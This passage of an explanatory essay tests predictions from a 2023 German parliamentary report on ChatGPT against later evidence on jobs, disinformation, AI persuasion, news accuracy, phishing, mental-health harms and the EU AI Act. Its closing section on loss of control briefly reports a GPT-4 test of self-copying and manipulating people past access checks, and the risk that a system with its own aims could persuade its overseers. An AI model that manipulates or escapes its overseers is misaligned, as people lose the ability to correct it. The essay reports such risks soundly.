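Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, so it is not limited to programmers. Education is a stronger alternative explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that people acquire in formal education, so graduates may be losing out because of AI.

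Over-hiring explains part of the decline but probably not all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 it was 13 points higher, relative to the least exposed, than in 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. A correction for over-hiring would account for the first 13 points of that fall. It should have ended in late 2022, when relative employment returned to its earlier level, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

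The national figures are a better reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government household survey, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. ADP's data include too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. The researchers call their findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

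A broader count also points to a lack of hiring. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US put the number of white-collar jobs in the United States 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to people never being hired and name AI as a possible cause. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall of 700,000, which doesn't depend on that assumption, seems at odds with the growth in the ADP sample. That sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and such firms tend to grow faster than the rest.

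### Denmark

If AI is reducing the number of jobs for beginners, the reduction should be largest at the firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, legal professionals and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

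They found no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. They also found that fewer young people were working in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced young people's employment any more than other workplaces had.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, though it has limitations. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them on the job, so the comparison group included AI users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not promising, but they warn that AI's effect is hard to isolate this way. Even without adopting AI, a firm may hire less because it expects AI to improve, for example, or because a competitor that uses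 AI has taken its customers. The Danish data also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since mid-2025.

Tasks had changed much more than employment. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Some of these tasks involved checking the AI's output or fitting it into existing procedures. Albrecht's expectations describe these Danish occupations well up to the end of 2024.

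### Germany

German evidence about AI's effect on young workers is recent. According to heise online's *Federal Government*, the federal government told the Green parliamentary group that nothing yet showed AI making it systematically harder to start a career, citing IAB studies that had found no significant decline among young employees. By October 2026, IAB had found such a decline. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) reports no general fall in employment because of AI but an increasingly negative effect on younger people, which IAB describes as small compared with that of the weak economy. The ifo Institute also sees a first effect on people starting their careers, according to the news report *Ifo: KI-Effekt am Arbeitsmarkt*.

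The weak economy makes the German figures hard to interpret, because timing alone cannot show what effect AI has had. IAB (2026) traces the weakness of the labour market back to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and attributes it to poor growth and a crisis of structural change. It expects 90,000 fewer people in work in 2026 than in 2025. A briefing published by Parlament Österreich, the Austrian parliament, makes a similar point about job cuts in the IT industry, which follow years of heavy hiring and coincide with a general downturn.

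Wohlrabe (2025), in *Mehr KI, weniger Jobs?*, found that AI's direct effect on jobs was still small but that many German firms expected cuts over the next five years. According to heise online's *Ifo survey*, more than a quarter of companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, 5.2 per cent expected extra jobs, and two thirds expected no change. In June 2026, Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* reported that about half of companies now considered such cuts possible. Considering cuts possible is weaker than expecting them, so the share of companies expecting cuts has not necessarily doubled.

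Albrecht's expectation may still hold for the total number of jobs in the long run. In a scenario from IAB, Germany has about as many jobs after 15 years with AI as without it, although some 1.6 million are created or lost along the way. This projection depends on assumptions about how the economy will adjust. Even if it proves right, the people who lose their jobs won't necessarily get the new ones.

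### Programmers

Albrecht wrote that AI could make programming much easier and faster but could not automate it entirely. He thought invented answers would hardly matter in programming, because code is relatively easy to check. That ease of checking has also made programming one of the fields where AI has advanced most.

People still take part in most programming work. Google DeepMind's AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure is a poor guide to how many programmers the company needs, since steering a change can take a minute or a day. In Germany, IT employment showed no sign of collapse up to 2025, when the number of people working in IT occupations rose to 1.61 million, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's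 *Der Arbeitsmarkt für IKT-Berufe im Kontext der Transformation*.

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of what AI can do alone. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

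An agent that falls short on nearly six projects in ten still leaves a lot for people to do, as Albrecht expected. Employees also often have to work out what the customer wants, whereas a freelance project comes with a finished brief. But almost all the employment data come from a time when AI could complete far fewer such projects alone, so they cannot show how employers will respond to systems this capable. The American payroll records end five months before the new score, and the Danish records almost two years before it.

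### Call centres and newsrooms

Albrecht thought that companies could automate call centres with ChatGPT, but only once its problems with long conversations and unreliable answers were solved. He also thought that AI could advise call centre staff while they talked to customers, which would help them without replacing them.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).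 Models have become more reliable but not fully reliable, so Albrecht's condition is only partly met, and a decline of roughly this size is what one would expect.

Albrecht thought journalists would be hard to replace because their work is varied and the machines were, as he put it, ultimately specialised. Many newsrooms had also already cut their staff as far as they could. When the Bavarian public broadcaster tried GPT-3, its staff found it quicker to research and write a text themselves than to check one the model had written. Today's models can search, write, translate and analyse data, so his point about specialisation no longer holds, but the point about checking still does as long as an editor has to verify every claim.

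Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on the pay or hours of Danish journalists who used chatbots. However, their records cover employees, so they would not include freelancers whom publishers stopped commissioning.

### Stress, workload and pay

Albrecht reported that people feared job losses, but above all that growing competition and stress would make working conditions worse. He drew partly on an earlier TAB report about IT services. He returned to the subject in his chapter on health, where he suggested that technological change, as a source of stress, might be contributing to mental illness.

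Payroll records do not measure stress, which may be one reason the debate has focused on the number of jobs. Surveys come closer to measuring it. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and recorded hours did not fall. So AI has mostly let people do more in the same working day. This could reduce drudgery or increase pressure, depending on who decides how workers use the saved time.

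The Danish answers lean towards the more pleasant possibility. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported greater benefits, including higher job satisfaction. Where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, 19 per cent of users reported saving more than an hour a day. But people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it. Some of the extra work also fell to others, as people who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks too. Workers can also be both more satisfied and more stressed.

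There is more evidence of competition, especially for beginners. In *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt* (Lohner, 2026), the labour researcher Oliver Schlenker says that AI can compete with young workers in particular, while older ones can benefit from it. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI drückt die Löhne* that many German companies already using AI expect wages to fall over the next five years, especially for people with little experience.

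Pay has changed little so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure to AI and the starting pay of young recruits. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Call centre workers may be doing worse. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who left their jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

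## Misinformation, misuse and harm to users

Albrecht expected language models to damage public debate by making disinformation campaigns cheaper and their posts more effective. Readers could previously judge a text partly by its form, but language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so readers now have to assess the content itself. He reported the view that the known countermeasures (detection software, regulation, monitoring of social media users and media literacy courses) were insufficient. He also cited the German Ethics Council's worry that people could lose trust in public debate and in democracy. He added his own view that this could happen even without malicious use, because the models blur the line between truth and falsehood.

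Any of these steps can fail even if the previous one holds. A campaign can publish many posts that nobody reads, people can read a false post without believing it, and trust can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much AI-made disinformation circulated

*Foreign Information Manipulation in the 2025 German Federal Election*, which ISD wrote with several partner organisations, describes foreign influence operations in the months before the February 2025 Bundestag election. In January 2025, the newsroom Correctiv reported that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had set up more than 100 German-language websites, partly with AI-generated text. In December 2025, the German government publicly blamed Russia for the campaign.

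A hundred websites show that disinformation has become cheap to produce, but not whether anyone read it. After the European election and three state elections of 2024, TAB concluded in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2024) that AI in campaigns had attracted much public attention but that there were few examples of its use. Some of those examples came from the parties. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, reported that the AfD and Volt used AI to improve their campaigns and that AI-generated material was often unlabelled.

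Evidence from other countries is similar. According to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, both campaigns in Argentina's 2023 presidential election used AI-generated pictures and videos, some with invented statements by the opponent. The agency also reports that people who shared them mostly labelled them as AI-made. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of its cases. In the other half, people could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

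These counts don't reliably cover AI-written text, which was Albrecht's concern. Fact-checkers can often recognise a fake video, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a short comment. The amount of AI-written disinformation is therefore much less certain than the number of deepfakes.

### Whether it persuades

Albrecht had little evidence about whether machine-written arguments change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a lot. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

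The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Reading 200 words by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with it by about 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

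The experiments also support Albrecht's point about cost. The researchers took a small, freely available model and used a second model to select the most promising of its possible replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of one version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but those claims were then less reliable. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Even so, people whose opinions changed had often taken in false claims.

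In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat ordinary people at persuasion by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They typed about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

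Albrecht was therefore right that language models can make political persuasion more effective. But the participants in both studies were paid, and the 2025 researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. The experiments show what happens once a campaign has someone's attention, which most campaigns lack.

### Whether trust fell

In January 2026, 46 per cent of German internet users said that most news could generally be trusted, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026). The figure in the same series of surveys was 43 per cent in early 2023, so trust in news has not fallen in Germany since Albrecht wrote. Worldwide it has dropped to 37 per cent, the lowest since the series began measuring it in 2015, according to the University of Oxford. It fell in 29 of the 48 countries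 and territories surveyed. People use the same chatbots in most of these places, so the differences in trust probably have a lot to do with national politics and media.

Even so, Germans have become less sure of their own judgement. The Leibniz Institute found that nearly half worried about telling fact from falsehood in online news, up from 42 per cent in 2024 and 2025. In a survey by the industry association Bitkom, 63 per cent found it hard to tell how reliable news sources are, according to osna.fm's *German Public Deeply Uneasy as Fake News and Deepfakes Flood Media Landscape*.

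People can be less sure of what they read online and still trust the news if they pay more attention to who published it. Albrecht considered a text's form and content but said little about its sender. In the Leibniz Institute's survey, the most trusted brands were the two public broadcasters' main news programmes and local newspapers, while only 13 per cent of respondents trusted AI-generated news. Paying attention to the publisher helps established news outlets, but it doesn't help a reader work out whether a stranger arguing in a comment section is a person, which is closer to what the Ethics Council had in mind.

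Evidence from elections up to early 2025 better supports the view that the alarm was exaggerated. Researchers found few deceptive AI fakes, and German trust in news held up. However, those campaigns mostly used AI to make posts, pictures and websites, and AI persuades best in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The record of 2024 is a poor guide to how those conversations will affect voters.

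### Wrong answers about the news

Chatbots also mislead people without anyone intending it, because they invent facts and sources. Albrecht considered this a serious problem for people searching for information with a chatbot, since the systems gave no sources and users could not easily check the answers.

In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including ARD, ZDF and Deutsche Welle, assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent of the answers, and 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

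The 20 per cent figure is a better measure of the share of false answers than the 45 per cent, though it is still far too high for a news service. Gemini also raised the overall figure a great deal, because 76 per cent of its answers had significant problems, mostly poor sourcing. The broadcasters compete for audiences with the companies they were judging, but that hardly explains why Gemini did so much worse than the other assistants.

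The EBU was still relying on these results in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026). Models have improved a lot since the test, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Newer audits suggest that the problem has partly changed form. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend credibility to conspiracy theories. In September 2026 the press freedom organisation RSF found chatbots passing on content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026). Users may never see where such disinformation came from.

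Albrecht thought that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically, would make errors like these more harmful. He expected ChatGPT's fluency, opacity and fame to strengthen this tendency. Only a fifth of people worldwide say they trust chatbot answers, according to Press Gazette. Among those who get news from chatbots, 44 per cent trust AI-generated news and only 4 per cent regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The higher trust in this group may simply mean that trusting people are more likely to use chatbots, but their habit of not checking sources is what Albrecht feared.

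So far few people in Germany are affected, as 5 per cent of internet users there get news from a chatbot in a given week. Actual exposure to AI-generated news is probably higher, because people who read the AI summary above their search results may not think of that as using a chatbot.

### Visitors and income for websites

Albrecht expected that website owners would lose an important source of income if a chatbot's answer satisfied people before they reached the site.

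The condition has largely been met. In a study of American browsing data from March 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1 per cent of visits with one. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, since Google doesn't show summaries for every kind of question. Similarly, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

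Publishers have lost visitors as a result. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google searches sent about a third fewer readers to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Some of that decline may come from changes to Google's ranking or from readers moving to social media. Losing readers reduces the income of sites funded by advertising, whereas subscription sites mainly lose potential new subscribers.

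In a footnote, Albrecht also predicted that chatbots would threaten the search companies' own business. That has not happened to Google, whose quarterly search revenue rose from nearly 40 billion dollars, the figure he cites, to about 57 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Unlike the publishers whose work it summarises, Google can place advertisements beside its summaries.

### Phishing and cyberattacks

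In his summary, Albrecht listed more effective phishing among the risks under discussion. Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other data, usually by e-mail. The chapter he refers to contains little about phishing. It mentions, as possibilities, that a chatbot could help to write criminal software or plan cyberattacks, and that users could still easily get round OpenAI's safeguards.

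Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about phishing on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Messages tailored to the recipient by AI got 54 per cent of people to click on a link, the same as messages by human experts, while generic messages got 12 per cent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI mainly makes expert-level phishing cheaper.

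Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described cyberattacks in similar terms. On 24 November 2026 it reported that attacks using AI tools had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

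According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of these attacks are thought to involve AI, but victims can rarely prove it, and a single weakness in widely used software can also cause a surge in reports.

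Albrecht's warning was right, although it was too brief to help anyone prepare. He discussed safeguards as something the provider builds into its chatbot, but many of the attackers the British agency described use open models, which they can run without a provider monitoring their use.

### People in mental distress

Albrecht chose mental health as his scenario for medicine. He saw some promise there, because a chatbot can reach people who live far from a therapist or find it easier to confide in a machine. But he called the use of language models in this field highly problematic. His starkest example was that GPT-3 had once recommended suicide to users, though the case he cites was a test by a health technology company, with a staff member playing the patient. He argued that even with better safeguards, nobody could fully control what a model based on probabilities would answer.

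Alleged harm to users has since led to lawsuits. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A settlement does not establish fault, and courts will find it hard to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a young person's life.

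OpenAI's own figures show how many people are involved. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

Many people have suicidal thoughts, and some will tell a chatbot before they tell anyone else, so the figure of 1.2 million people does not mean that ChatGPT caused their suicidal thoughts. But with so many people affected, even a rare kind of bad answer will reach many who are in danger. OpenAI said that its newest model responded as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent for an earlier version. It had also acknowledged that safeguards could weaken over long conversations. Albrecht had noted ChatGPT's trouble with long conversations too, but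 as a technical weakness that he did not connect with users in distress.

Automation bias explains only part of the harm the families allege. Their lawsuits also describe young people who became attached to a chatbot that was always available and tended to agree with them. Albrecht came closer to this in a footnote reporting the philosopher Carissa Véliz's criticism that chatbots manipulate people when they imitate feelings, for example by using emojis.

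The hopeful side of his scenario has also gained support. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among those who used it, considerably more than among those on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas a teenager using an ordinary chatbot has no such supervision.

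### The EU AI Act

Albrecht placed much of his hope in the AI Act, which the European Union was still negotiating. He considered it especially urgent to make the models and their data more transparent, label the models' output, and protect users' data effectively. The EU adopted the law in 2024 and is introducing it in stages.

| Duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on some practices, including seriously harmful manipulation | Apply since February 2025 |
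| Documentation and a public summary of training data for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; disclosing deepfakes and some AI-written text | Apply since August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as marking examinations or selecting job applicants | Apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027 |

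Transparency has improved less than Albrecht wanted. He reported that researchers had criticized OpenAI for its secrecy about GPT-4. Developers must now record technical details of their models for the authorities, but need to publish only a summary of the training data.

In 2023 Albrecht could write that German law contained no general duty to label AI-written text. Since 2 August 2026 publishers have had to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption depends on whether a review took place, and a careless review can miss a lot. People who spread disinformation are the least likely to comply, so readers mainly learn more about honest publishers.

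The AI Act leaves data protection largely to the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applied when Albrecht wrote his report. The postponed rules matter most for the subjects his committee cared about, because schools, universities and employers can use AI to mark examinations or sort applications for another year before the Act's main safeguards for those uses take effect.

### Loss of control

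Albrecht says very little about the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. In one footnote he mentions a safety test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself over the internet and manipulate people into helping it past access checks. In another he links to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and to two critical replies. He does not discuss the arguments on either side.

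The omission was understandable in a two-month study of the free version of ChatGPT, which could do little except answer. European regulators have since given the subject more weight. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. These risks can also combine, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to check it.
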